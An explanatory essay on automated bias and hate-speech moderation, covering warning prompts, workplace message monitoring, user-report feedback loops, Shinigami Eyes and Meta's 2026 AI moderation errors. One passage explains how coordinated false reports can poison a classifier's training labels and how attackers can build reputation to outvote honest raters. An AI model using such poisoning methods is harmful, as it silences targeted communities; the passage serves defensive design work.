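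Members can use their own filter, which applies the same ready-made lists on their device. Discord says it doesn't send their messages to its servers for filtering. If the filter hides a harmless message, only that member misses it. In a Discord server where people disagree about swearing, it would make sense to keep the shared rules short and leave the rest to this filter.

### Warning the writer first

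A chat application can also show the writer a warning and let them decide. Twitter tested this in a randomised trial, in which some users saw a prompt asking them to reconsider when a model flagged their tweet as offensive. *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021) reports that users who saw a prompt cancelled the tweet 9% of the time and revised it 22% of the time. Of the revised tweets, 37% became less offensive.

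For every 100 prompts, writers dropped about 9 tweets, made about 8 milder, changed about 14 without making them milder, and posted 69 unchanged. Users in the group with prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets, and the proportion of offensive replies to their tweets was also 6% lower. The drop in offensive replies suggests that a little restraint can spread to other people, though both effects are small.

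These percentages don't separate offensive tweets from harmless ones that the model flagged by mistake, and cancelling a tweet is a success only if the tweet was offensive. If half the prompts were wrong and people cancelled harmless and offensive tweets equally often, Twitter would have lost four or five harmless tweets for every 100 prompts. Blocking all 100 tweets instead would have removed 50 harmless ones.

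But the prompts would also have stopped only four or five of the 50 offensive tweets. If writers cancel flagged tweets equally often whether or not they are offensive, prompts stop far fewer tweets than blocking does, with the same proportion of mistakes. That proportion falls only if writers tend to recognize when the model is wrong and ignore the prompt. This seems likely for someone who wrote "kill him" about a video game. It's less certain for someone who gets warnings about ordinary sentences in their own dialect, and who may eventually decide to write less.

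ConvoWizard, a research tool for Reddit discussions, uses the conversation as well as the draft. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025) explains that it shows users how likely a discussion is to turn hostile and whether their reply would make matters worse. Reading the thread should prevent some of the mistakes that come from scoring a message alone, but survey participants in *Thread With Caution* (2022) reported others. One complained that ConvoWizard treated text they had quoted from someone else as their own words. Another said it seemed to find a danger of tension in everything.

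A third participant almost always knew when a conversation was becoming uncivil and posted anyway. They wrote that the warning "rarely shamed me into not posting", although to their surprise it occasionally did. Another participant wanted Reddit to build the feature in. These individual views don't show how often the warnings were wrong, but they show two ways a warning can fail. Better classification would help the person with the quotation, but not the one who knowingly posted in uncivil conversations.

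ConvoWizard also predicts tension, not bias. Telling someone that their joke was racist will probably raise the tension in a discussion, so a warning about that reply would be accurate. But it would be bad advice for anyone who thinks that racist jokes deserve an answer.

On 12 August 2024, Twitch announced an experiment with prompts in live chat, according to Dataconomy (2024). When someone tries to send a message that the model finds potentially harmful, they see a box with the question "are you sure you want to send this?" and the option to "send anyway" (Dot Esports' *Twitch to begin using AI to warn you*). Twitch's example of a harmful message was "you are a butthead". Many users found this inoffensive and doubted that the model could tell jokes and irony from real harm, according to EarlyGame's *Twitch Set To Use AI To Stop Harmful Messages In Chat*.

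Twitch fully rolled out the prompts during 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Twitch's hate speech moderation report under code of conduct* (2026). The results from Twitter might not apply there because a chat message, unlike a tweet, often can't wait a minute while its writer reconsiders. Viewers may get into the habit of clicking "send anyway" without reading the warning. It's unclear whether the prompts use the same classifier as AutoMod. If they do, they will mostly warn people about particular words.

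### Monitoring at work

In workplace chat, software can flag a message for a reviewer without stopping it. Microsoft's Purview Communication Compliance checks messages in Teams, the company's chat application, as well as email and some outside applications, including WhatsApp. An employer's administrator chooses from classifiers that include "Discrimination", "Targeted harassment", "Threat" and "Profanity". One of the ready-made policies described in Microsoft's *Create and manage communication compliance policies* uses the first three and sends every match for review.

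The reviewer, whom Microsoft calls an investigator, sees the flagged message with the key phrases highlighted. By default, the system replaces the sender's and recipient's names with pseudonyms to reduce bias. The investigator can dismiss the flag, remove the message from Teams or notify the sender that it may have been inappropriate. Microsoft says the system takes no action until a person has looked at the message.

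Review by an investigator is much better for the employee than an automatic penalty, but it means that someone at the company reads private messages that broke no rule. Suppose that 1,000 employees each send 50 messages a day and that five of the 50,000 are discriminatory. A very good classifier, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, would flag four of the five and about 50 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flagged messages would be harmless. Over a year of 230 working days, the investigator would read 11 or 12 harmless messages from the average employee.

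Some employees would probably be flagged more often than others. An employee might tell a colleague in Teams that a customer called her the n-word, and quote him. A detector that reacts to slurs would flag the message, as such detectors do with other accounts of racism. An investigator who reads the whole message should dismiss the flag, but the highlighting draws attention to the slur, and human readers also tend to treat such accounts as violations. Even if the investigator dismisses the flag, the company now knows about an incident that she had mentioned only to a colleague. If she had been describing her manager, she might have wanted to decide for herself whether to complain.

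Pseudonyms help less than they seem to in a case like this, because a message about a particular customer or meeting can reveal who wrote it. If an investigator misreads the message, the writer could receive a warning about discriminatory language that affects a promotion or a job. On Twitch, the same mistake usually leads only to the removal of one message.

Microsoft lists false positives among the system's limitations and names message senders as the people they affect. Its remedies are human review and a button that investigators can use to report a misclassified message to Microsoft. The investigator, not the employee who wrote the message, decides whether to share it. Microsoft calls false positive and true positive rates two of its most important measures of the classifiers, but its overview of the system gives neither rate.

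At a question-and-answer event in January 2025, hosted on Microsoft's community site by TrevorRusher (2025), a customer asked what a large company could do about "many many false positives" from classifiers such as the one for profanity. A Microsoft employee replied that customers could send feedback, which the company would use over time to retrain the models, and could add conditions to their policies in the meantime. Requiring a keyword as well as a high score, for instance, would reduce the number of flags, but the policy would then miss discriminatory messages that don't contain the keyword, as word lists do.

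The discrimination classifier may miss a lot of discrimination. Microsoft said the preview version aimed to find "explicit discriminatory language", according to Handsontek's *Announcing Communication Compliance discrimination classifier (preview)*. It could therefore miss a manager's polite explanation that a candidate with a foreign name "wouldn't fit in", which isn't explicit. Similarly, Petri's *Microsoft 365 Communications Compliance Takes New Look at Employee Interaction* says that insults can pass most machine-learning tests if the writer words them elaborately enough. The article also stresses that reviewers have to read flagged messages in context, because what offends one person is normal to another.

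Microsoft's marketing page says that 60% of information workers think detecting offensive language would boost company morale. They might answer differently if told how many of their own harmless messages someone would read. Employees can also report inappropriate Teams messages to the same reviewers, through a menu that Microsoft turns on by default. These reports at least come from someone in the conversation who thought the message was a problem.

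## What happens when user reports decide what or who is flagged?

A user who clicks "report" may be complaining about a racist post that the tool missed or about a harmless post that it flagged. If developers let reports change the tool, the first kind of report leads it to flag more and the second leads it to flag less. Developers therefore need both kinds in roughly the right proportion, which they will rarely get.

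Anyone who sees a post can report it as racist, but far fewer people are in a position to report a wrong flag. In Teams, the investigator can send Microsoft a misclassified message, but the employee who wrote it can't. Perspective took corrected scores from developers, not from commenters. (A platform's appeals process is another route, at least for writers who know that they have lost a post.)

### One trip around the loop

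In a reporting loop, user reports change the tool, which changes what people see and therefore what they report next. Suppose some racists start using the name of a fruit as code for an ethnic minority. A reader notices one of these posts and clicks "racist, missed". The software stores the post and perhaps the reporter's identity.

A moderator, a language model, or a rule such as "three reports make a post racist" could then turn the report into a label. If the developer adds a word from the post to a list, the effect is immediate and crude. If the developer saves the post as a training example, nothing happens until the next retraining, and then the effect is hard to predict. The developer might also lower the threshold for flagging all posts, or put the writer's account on a list.

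Suppose a developer adds a fruit's name to the list of blocked words because racists use it as code. The detector then hides recipes as well as racist posts. The racists soon switch to another word, while other people keep using the name for the fruit, so a growing share of the hidden posts is harmless. Few users complain, because they can't see the hidden recipes, and the developer may take the lack of complaints as proof that the new entry works.

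User reports can lead a developer to keep making a tool stricter, even when most of its errors are false positives. Suppose a tool misses 20 racist posts a day and wrongly hides 100 harmless ones. If readers report one in ten of the missed posts, the developer gets two reports a day. If they report only one in 200 of the wrongly hidden posts, the developer gets one every two days. The tool makes five times as many false positives as false negatives, but the developer gets four times as many reports of false negatives. A developer who follows the reports will make the tool stricter, and it will hide even more harmless posts.

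An extension that hides a post behind a placeholder is better than one that removes it without trace, because readers can open the post and dispute the decision to hide it.

### Who reports, and what

Most people who see something offensive probably scroll past it, so reports come from the few who bother. They might be the people a post hurts most, or people with a lot of spare time.

Suppose a tool misses 100 posts attacking Black people and 100 attacking Roma, on a site with many Black readers and very few Roma. If readers report ten of the anti-Black posts and two of the anti-Roma ones, the developer will think the tool misses five times as many anti-Black posts as anti-Roma ones. Retraining on those reports should help the tool catch anti-Black posts but do little for anti-Roma ones. Roma readers may then leave the site, and reports of anti-Roma posts will stop.

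People also report things that aren't racist. On the neighbourhood platform that researchers studied, users disproportionately flagged posts in which people described racism they had experienced. A classifier trained on those flags would learn to flag such posts too. Asking only the targeted group doesn't settle such cases either, because its members disagree about what to report.

### Noise and malice

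Random mistakes in reports do less damage than one might expect. Suppose that a share *n* of labels is wrong at random, in both directions. If the true share of racist posts among those containing some phrase is *q*, the share labelled racist will be

*n* + (1 − 2*n*)*q*.

If 10% of labels are wrong, a phrase that is racist 5% of the time appears racist 14% of the time, and one that is racist 60% of the time appears racist 58% of the time. The second phrase still looks much worse. As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, a model with enough examples can learn which phrases are worse.

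Malicious labels are all wrong in the same direction. For example, a training set of 100,000 posts might include 200 that contain a phrase common in one community, and 10 of those 200 might be racist. If a group of users gets 150 of the harmless ones labelled racist, the share of posts with the phrase that are labelled racist rises from 5% to 80%, and a classifier may well learn that the phrase is a slur. This changes only 0.15% of the labels in the training set. Randomly mislabelling 10% of the posts would change about 10,000 labels and hurt this community less.

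The attack would barely change the score on a general accuracy test, because few of the test posts would contain the phrase. A large language model with a written policy should resist the attack better, since it has already learned how people use the phrase and doesn't need training on reports. Fine-tuning the model on whatever users flag would weaken that protection.

Some people organise false reports. In December 2021 Meta took down a network in Vietnam whose members had used fake accounts to send Facebook hundreds, and sometimes thousands, of complaints about people who criticised the government. A bias detector that counts reports would have the same weakness, and a small developer has no team to investigate. Copied wording used to reveal some campaigns, but it is now of little use as a clue because a language model can write ten different complaints in a few seconds.

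### Ten accounts against three

Suppose an extension's shared list hides a post for everyone if at least five accounts have voted on it and most of them call it racist. A woman writes, "He told me to go back to my own country. I was born in Leeds." Two people who dislike her report the post as racist from the ten accounts they run between them, and three ordinary readers click "not racist". The extension hides her post by ten votes to three.

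Suppose a post is hidden after a vote of ten to three. Other readers would probably have defended it, but they never see it, so the vote doesn't change. Raising the minimum from five votes to 20 would force attackers to open more accounts, which is easy, but it would also stop a small community from getting a genuinely racist post hidden.

The developer could instead weight reporters by their record. If a reporter is right with probability *p*, the weight is

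ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, because their vote carries no information. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets about 2.2. This is the best possible weighting if reporters make their mistakes independently and the post was equally likely to be racist or not before anyone voted. If the three ordinary readers are each right 90% of the time, the results are:

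| Rule | "Racist" | "Not racist" | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account, one vote | 10 | 3 | Hidden |
| Weighted, ten new accounts treated as right half the time | 0 | 6.6 | Visible |
| Weighted, ten accounts right 70% of the time | 8.5 | 6.6 | Hidden |
| The same ten accounts counted as one | 0.8 | 6.6 | Visible |

Weighting reports by past accuracy therefore defeats lazy attackers, but more patient ones can first build up a good record by reporting posts full of obvious slurs, which takes very little judgement. Ten accounts that have each been right about 66% of the time are enough to outvote the three readers.

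The formula fails here because two people run all ten accounts. A developer can look for accounts that repeatedly vote the same way within minutes of each other and count them as one. But honest friends in a group chat also see the same posts at the same time and react alike, so this will discount some real reporters.

If the software treats the winning side of a vote as right, hiding the woman's post makes the ten accounts' reports count for more and the three readers' count for less, which makes the next attack easier. Each account's accuracy has to be judged by something outside the vote, such as its reports on posts that trusted people have read carefully.

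### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the feature on X that lets users attach context to misleading posts, has a different safeguard. A note doesn't appear just because most raters like it. It has to appeal to people who usually disagree with each other. The program predicts each rating as

rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here μ is a constant for all ratings, *i*ᵤ is how generous the user tends to be, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is regardless of viewpoint. The last term multiplies a number for the user's viewpoint by one for the note's, and it is positive when they are on the same side. The program finds the values that best fit the whole history of ratings, with a penalty for large values, so the viewpoints come from who has agreed with whom, without any data on people's politics. A note normally needs an *i*ₙ of at least 0.40 to appear.

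For the woman's post, a vote of 1 means "racist" and 0 means "not racist". In this simple version, μ is 0.5, and the penalty and differences in generosity are left out. If past votes put the ten accounts at +1 and the three readers at −1, a viewpoint of 0.5 for the report explains every vote, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the ten accounts and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the readers. *i*ₙ is then zero, so the report fails, and it would still fail if another hundred accounts at +1 voted "racist". If the three readers had also voted "racist", *i*ₙ would have been 0.5 and the report would have passed.

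To win, the attackers would need accounts that had voted like the other side long enough to pass as its members. Building such accounts is possible, but it takes far more work than opening new ones.

The method would probably work less well for racism than for misleading claims. Prejudice against a small minority can be common on both sides of the political divide, so a post attacking Roma might never get enough votes from either side to be flagged. Opposing sides can also agree on a false report, as the left and right seem to have done when they silenced accounts of racism on the neighbourhood platform. Most notes that users propose on X never appear. A missing note leaves a post as it was, but if a racist post stays visible until both sides agree, and they never do, the people it attacks go on reading it.

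### Approved reporters and random samples

A developer can also accept labels only from approved users. This shuts out the ten accounts unless one of them gets approved. But a small group can't read everything, and the choice of members affects what the group overlooks or misjudges. If they all dislike the same dialect, other users can't outvote them.

None of these rules finds the racist posts that nobody reports. To find those, someone has to read a random sample of unflagged posts. If a reviewer reads 1,000 of them and finds three that are racist, then about 0.3% of the posts the tool lets through are racist, though the true figure could plausibly be from 0.06% to 0.9%. In a friendly chat, where the tool might miss one message in 10,000, the reviewer would probably find nothing. Sampling takes a lot of reading where racism is rare, but the results don't depend on who complains, so ten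 coordinated accounts can't affect them.

A small developer would probably do best to treat a report as a request to read the post, not as a vote. Ten reports would move the woman's post to the top of the queue, and a moderator or a good language model would read it and leave it up. The number of reporting accounts would no longer decide the result, though attackers could still waste the moderator's time and moderators would still make mistakes.

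### Shinigami Eyes

A mistaken report about a person does more damage than a mistaken report about a post. For example, *Labels and moderation*, from the social network Bluesky, explains that a label on an account puts warnings on everything the account posts. If the label is wrong and the person posts 500 times a year, that one mistake produces 500 false positives a year.

Shinigami Eyes is a browser extension that colours the names of people and pages red if its list has them as transphobic and green if it has them as trans-friendly. The labels come from users. It works on sites including Facebook, Twitter, Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. Its developer says on the extension's Chrome Web Store page that it can be hard to tell at a glance whether a feminist or LGB(T) page is friendly to trans people.

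In February 2021 a programme on Norwegian national radio raised concerns about the browser extension Shinigami Eyes. The host, Hilde Sandvik, had downloaded it and explained that she could now mark another participant as trans-hostile for an opinion voiced in the discussion. Electronic Frontier Norway (EFN), a digital rights group, then read the extension's source code and complained to Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet. EDRi's *Electronic Frontier Norway (EFN) reports "Shinigami Eyes" to the Norwegian DPA* (2021) describes what the group found.

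When a user marked someone, the extension sent the label to a rented Amazon server in the United States. Labels seemed to go through an editorial check before the developer added them to the next update. Users saw their own labels at once, but others saw them only if they met "some trustworthiness criteria (including human validation)", according to the extension's website, as quoted by a reviewer in Mozilla's *Reviews for Shinigami Eyes*. Nobody outside the project knew who the reviewers were or what rules they followed.

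The extension stores its list as a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at zero. To add a name, the developer runs it through several hash functions, formulas that turn any text into a number, and sets the bits at those positions to one. To check a name, the extension calculates its positions and looks whether all the bits there are one. Every listed name passes, but so does an unlisted name if other people's names happen to have set all of its bits. With *k* hash functions, *m* bits and *N* names, the chance of such a false match is about

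(1 − e^(−*kN*/*m*))^*k*.

With ten bits per name and seven hash functions, the false positive rate is about 0.8%. Someone who scrolled past 500 unlisted names would see about four in the wrong colour, though nobody had reported them. With 20 bits per name and 14 functions, the rate falls to about one in 15,000. These settings are only examples, and EFN pointed out the risk without estimating it for Shinigami Eyes.

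A Bloom filter also makes it harder to get off the list. Nobody can read the names out of it, but anyone with the extension can check a particular name. To remove one name, the developer has to rebuild the whole filter, because resetting that name's bits to zero could also remove other names that share them.

### Why Norway banned it

Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, banned the browser extension Shinigami Eyes on 14 June 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Norway* page. The developer had three weeks to appeal, according to MLex's *Browser extension Shinigami Eyes banned by Norwegian data watchdog* (2022). Datatilsynet explains in its annual report, *Årsrapport for 2022*, that it imposed the ban because the extension had no legal basis for processing the data and because the people on the list were not told that someone was mapping them.

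Both reasons come from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which also applies in Norway. It covers information about any identifiable person, including a username with a colour attached. Anyone who processes such data needs one of six legal grounds. The people on the list hadn't consented, so the obvious one to try was "legitimate interests". *Privacy Corner* (2024), a newsletter from the law firm Schjødt, sets out the test for this ground. The interest must be lawful, clear, honest and present. The processing must be necessary, which it isn't if something less intrusive would work equally well. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the interest in processing their data.

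Protecting trans people from abuse could satisfy the first part. Women's Declaration International's Norwegian branch, WDI Norge, which opposes recognising trans women as women, had also complained about the extension. 4W, a site that shares the group's views, reports in *Internet App Targeting Women Banned in Norway* that WDI Norge celebrated the ban but objected that Datatilsynet had accepted the tool's purpose as legitimate. If that's right, Datatilsynet banned the extension because of how it worked rather than its purpose.

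It could fail the rest of the test. Users can block people themselves, which is less intrusive than a shared list, though it protects them only after they have encountered the person. Someone wrongly coloured red could lose friends or work without learning why. The duty to inform people would have helped by making them aware of the label so that they could dispute it.

EFN also argued in its complaint that the red and green labels recorded especially sensitive data. Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the processing of such data, which includes political opinions, philosophical beliefs and sexual orientation. Datatilsynet has interpreted this category broadly. When it fined the dating app Grindr, it held that merely being a user was information about someone's sexual orientation or sex life, according to PogoWasRight's *The Court of Appeal upholds the fine against Grindr*.

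The green labels worried EFN too. The extension could mark trans people as trans-friendly without their consent, and anyone who wanted to harass them could easily use the labels to find them. EDRi published this account in March 2021, when nobody outside the service knew who ran it. EFN couldn't rule out that transphobic people had built it to identify their opponents.

### The defence, and what followed

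The case for Shinigami Eyes is that trusting the wrong person can do trans people serious harm. A harasser who publishes a trans person's details may out them to their family. In an April 2024 review on Google's store page, a streamer wrote that the extension helped them keep an eye on people who had dealt with them or their friends before, some of whom might be "lying to my face". A classifier that judges each post separately can't do this, because someone who is polite today may have been abusive last week.

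That is a serious argument, and the ban doesn't refute it. But the extension protects people only if its labels are accurate, and some of its supporters came to doubt them. In *Reviews for Shinigami Eyes*, cryptsoup says it helped them block some truly hostile people, then describes a rise in false flags used to harass trans and intersex people. paradoxkin, a trans reviewer on the same site, says they turned red after a petty argument because the other person got friends to mark them as unsafe. This is the ten-accounts problem, except that the target is a person and the attackers may be real people who believe what they are saying.

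Some five-star reviews in Mozilla's *Reviews for Shinigami Eyes* defend the labels. They say that the extension works as intended and that its critics are transmasculine people who are angry at being called out for hostility to trans women and have organised a campaign of bad reviews. All these claims are anonymous, and outsiders can't check them. Another reviewer, Sunny Haven, suggests this is because the extension shows no reason for a label, and wants every label to come with a public reason and a link to the evidence.

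That would help with false accusations, but it wouldn't settle what "transphobic" means. The developer told Nyx, a reviewer who had withdrawn earlier criticism, that transmasculine, intersex and xenogender people were welcome but should not use the phrase "AFAB trans woman" ("assigned female at birth"). The developer argued that the phrase forces trans women to describe themselves in terms that help people who reject them. Someone could disagree with this in good faith, but most people who see a name in red will assume something much worse than a dispute over terminology.

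The ratings are just as sharply divided. In May 2026, Mozilla's page for *Shinigami Eyes* had 1,384 ratings, of which 828 were one star, 461 were five stars and 7% were in between. The average was 2.5, compared with 3.9 in Google's store about a year earlier. A campaign could have produced either score.

Google's and Mozilla's stores both kept offering Shinigami Eyes after the ban. Google's showed 60,000 users in April 2025, and Mozilla's showed 36,774 in May 2026. Datatilsynet lists 17 fines for 2022 and 22 cases that reached the appeals board that year, and Shinigami Eyes is in neither list. Grindr, which has lawyers and revenue, got a fine of 65 million kroner. A fine would be hard to collect from the developer of Shinigami Eyes, who gives an email address as contact.

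### Could the same rules reach a list of racists?

If an extension's users submitted names and it coloured "racists" red for everyone else, it would probably need a legal basis and would normally have to inform the people listed. Avoiding racist abuse is surely a legitimate interest, so the dispute would be over whether the list is necessary and whether that interest outweighs the rights of the people on it, as with Shinigami Eyes. A "racist" label might also count as information about someone's political opinions. The developer could argue that people had made these opinions public themselves, which is true of a politician who campaigns on them but not of someone labelled for a joke or a quotation, or of the woman from Leeds.

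A purely private list is safer. DataGuidance notes that the law doesn't apply to what a person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", so someone who keeps a list on their own computer of people to avoid should be fine. Sharing the list with thousands of strangers is hardly a household activity, but the cases in between are less clear. Van de Sloot (2023) writes in *Home is where the heart is* that "ambiguity and uncertainty have plagued the exemption". In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption didn't cover Jehovah's Witnesses who took notes about the people they visited. A Discord group with a shared list of racists might not be covered either.

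The developer also could not simply blame the users who supplied the names. Schjødt discusses a case in which an anonymous user posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace that falsely presented a woman as a sex worker. The site removed it within about an hour, but the EU's Court of Justice still held the operator jointly responsible for the personal data. A developer who chooses the categories, checks the submissions and sends out the list has far more control than the marketplace operator had.

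The law can also apply to someone outside Europe who monitors people's behaviour in Norway, so living abroad isn't a complete defence. The law leaves some room for free expression, and Norway changed it in January 2022 to give clearer guidance on how to weigh free expression against privacy. An article that names a public figure and links to their racist statements would have a good chance of protection as journalism, much better than a name marked in red with no explanation.

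The detectors in earlier sections mostly raise fewer concerns, because they score text on one person's screen and don't keep a shared list of people. A tool like Hate Meter Scanner raises more, because it searches people's profiles for hate speech keywords, even if it calculates each result from scratch.

### Coincidence Detector

In 2016 an extension called Coincidence Detector used the same mechanism against Jews. It put three pairs of parentheses around any name on a web page that was also on its list, so that antisemites could see which journalists, politicians and businesspeople were supposedly Jewish. Users could suggest names to add. The extension's name was a sarcastic reference to the idea that the number of Jews in such positions was no coincidence. Google removed it that June for breaking the Chrome Web Store's rules on hate speech.

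Like Shinigami Eyes, Coincidence Detector compared names on a page with a list that users helped to write, and marked the matches. But it recorded people's ancestry, or what somebody guessed from a surname, while Shinigami Eyes is meant to record how people treat others. Google could remove Coincidence Detector for its purpose alone. A rule against marking names would have banned both extensions, whereas a rule against hateful purposes would have allowed Shinigami Eyes, even though its labels could still ruin someone's reputation or lead a harasser to a trans person.

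Many Jews on Twitter, and others in solidarity with them, responded by putting the parentheses around their own names. A word list that treated the symbol as antisemitic would have flagged them too.

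## What happens to people whose posts or accounts are removed by mistake?

The harm from a wrong flag depends mostly on how many people can no longer see the text. Suppose someone with 2,000 followers posts once a day, every follower reads every post, and a filter wrongly flags 1% of the posts. If one follower uses the filter to hide posts, that follower misses three or four a year. If the platform uses it to remove posts, all 2,000 followers miss them, for a total of about 7,300 lost readings a year. A one-month ban would prevent 60,000 readings.

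When a chat application blocks a message by mistake, only the people in that chat miss it. A mistaken ban does more harm, because the writer may also lose old posts, private messages and contacts, and can't tell followers where else to find them.

An extension meant to filter posts for one reader can cause a platform to remove them for everyone if it automatically reports whatever it flags. Every copy of the extension uses the same model, so every copy makes the same mistakes. If 200 users scroll past a post in which someone quotes a racist insult, the platform may receive 200 reports that look like the opinions of 200 people, although nobody has read the post or organised a campaign. If the platform's own detector also reacts to slurs, the reports will seem to confirm its result. An extension that prepares a report and waits for the user to send it is much safer, because the user has a chance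 to read the post first.

### Meta's move to AI in 2026

Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March 2026 that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. It promised to deploy the systems only once they consistently did better than its current methods. It said people would still play a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

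Meta said that in early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught before. The announcement gave no test results for hate speech.

By June, Meta was using large language models instead of people to handle roughly half of its review requests, and it aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, citing the Financial Times). One insider said that the models still removed harmless posts or quietly reduced their reach, and that such a fast rollout had too little oversight (The Decoder, *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*).

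*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells several cases from a July New York Times report on people whose accounts were removed by mistake. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English from Portugal through accounts with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta told her it had flagged the accounts for deletion because of fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and said she could not request another review.

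Athenia Rodney had run JuneteenthNY, named after the holiday that marks the end of slavery in the United States, for 17 years. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta's staff on LinkedIn, but she got the accounts back only after the New York Times stepped in.

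Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, these cases aren't evidence against the new systems. The two bans described here also had nothing to do with hate speech. But they show how hard it can be to reverse a mistake, whichever system made it. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

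### Political pages in the autumn

On 17 October, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Its administrators couldn't get back in for several hours. A Meta spokesman first blamed unusually high activity. The next day he explained that Meta's security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts, at about four times the previous volume, and had wrongly classified the account as a bot (Hutchinson (2026), in *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI*).

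If Meta's explanation is right, it didn't misjudge anything No Kings had written. The case still matters for bias detectors because some extensions could also look like bots. An extension that reads only posts the browser has already loaded makes no extra requests, but one that opens profiles or files reports in bursts could be mistaken for a bot, and someone who installed it to report racism might lose their own account.

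In Brazil, President Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of restricting the sharing of some of his posts before the election. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors, but prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate, which undermined that explanation. The electoral court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or face a fine of about $98,000 a day. Whereas Hanson waited a week for a refusal, Meta told the court after this order that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours, as Wallace reports.

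On 25 November, the Guardian published the concerns of Meta employees, which Dupré (2026) summarises in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. The employees said the AI systems often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts they shouldn't have. Some teams had shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size, and people with a complicated case found it much harder to reach anyone who could help, even if they knew someone at the company.

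Meta replied that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more actual violations. It added that people can appeal. The employees are anonymous and have watched colleagues lose their jobs, so they may notice the failures more than the successes. Meta gave only averages from its own tests. Both sides could easily be right, because a system can make fewer mistakes overall but more in cases that need cultural knowledge.

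### Why fewer mistakes can mean more wrongful removals

A figure of 13% fewer mistakes is a statement about a rate, and the number of people affected also depends on how much the platform removes. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts its precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of the year, so about 9% of Facebook's removals were wrong. Suppose human reviewers have that error rate and an AI system cuts it by 13%:

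| | Posts removed | Share wrongly removed | Wrongful removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 1,000,000 | 9% | 90,000 |
| AI, same volume | 1,000,000 | 7.8% | about 78,000 |
| AI, 15% more removals | 1,150,000 | 7.8% | about 90,000 |
| AI, 50% more removals | 1,500,000 | 7.8% | about 117,000 |

If removals grow by more than about 15%, more people lose a post by mistake than before. Finding 10% more violations would, on its own, bring wrongful removals to about 85,000, which is still fewer than before.

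The volume could well grow faster than that. Meta says its new systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, whereas earlier it covered around 80 languages. Software can also check posts that no company would pay a person to read. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) says that if precision stays the same and Meta acts on more content, it will make more mistakes.

In early 2025, by contrast, Meta loosened its rules, removed less, and reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by roughly half. SMEX, a digital rights group, argued that this drop was largely a by-product of reduced enforcement. A platform could avoid all wrongful removals by removing nothing, but then all the racist content would stay up. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported in 2026 that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025 (Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax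 community standards have led to increased harassment*).

Even a low error rate can mean many mistaken removals. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted that quarter. That was more than 36.5 million pieces of content on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, according to Nightingale in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*.

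These figures are of little use for estimating how often posts are wrongly removed as hate speech. With precision above 90%, 36.5 million mistakes imply at least 365 million removals on Facebook, a large share of them presumably spam. In one quarter of early 2025, Facebook acted on only 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, the fewest since 2018 (Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*). If the number was similar later that year, hate speech made up less than 1% of removals. Even if all of those hate speech removals had been mistakes, they would have lowered overall precision by less than one percentage point.

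Meta estimates precision by having people relabel a sample of removed content, with a third person to settle disagreements (Meta's *Precision* (2025)). This method is sound and much better than counting complaints, but the labellers may share the first reviewer's blind spots. If none of them knows the dialect of a harmless post, they may all call it a violation, and Meta will count the removal as correct.

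Automation also changes the pattern of errors. Human reviewers make many scattered mistakes, and a model trained on their past decisions can partly average these out, which may be why Meta's models outperformed the reviewers whose decisions they were trained on. Training won't average out mistakes that most reviewers shared, such as treating an account of racism as an attack. The 13% improvement could therefore come almost entirely from fewer careless mistakes, with little change for the people whom reviewers already misjudged.

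A fault in one automated system can also affect everyone at once, whereas thousands of human reviewers are unlikely to all start making the same mistake at the same time. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls "a very brief period".

### What people lose and what they stop saying

People like the Hansons, who run a business through their account, lose customers when it is removed, and those customers may never learn why the lessons stopped. Even if Meta lets the Hansons open another account, they would have to find a million followers again. Someone with 200 followers loses less money but is also less likely to get press coverage.

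The best-known evidence about who loses posts predates the current models. For *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed social media users in the United States. Black people, transgender people and political conservatives reported more removals than others. Black participants often lost posts about racism or racial justice, and transgender participants lost posts that followed the rules but that platforms had treated as adult content. Conservatives' removed posts more often broke the rules, for example by containing misinformation or hate speech.

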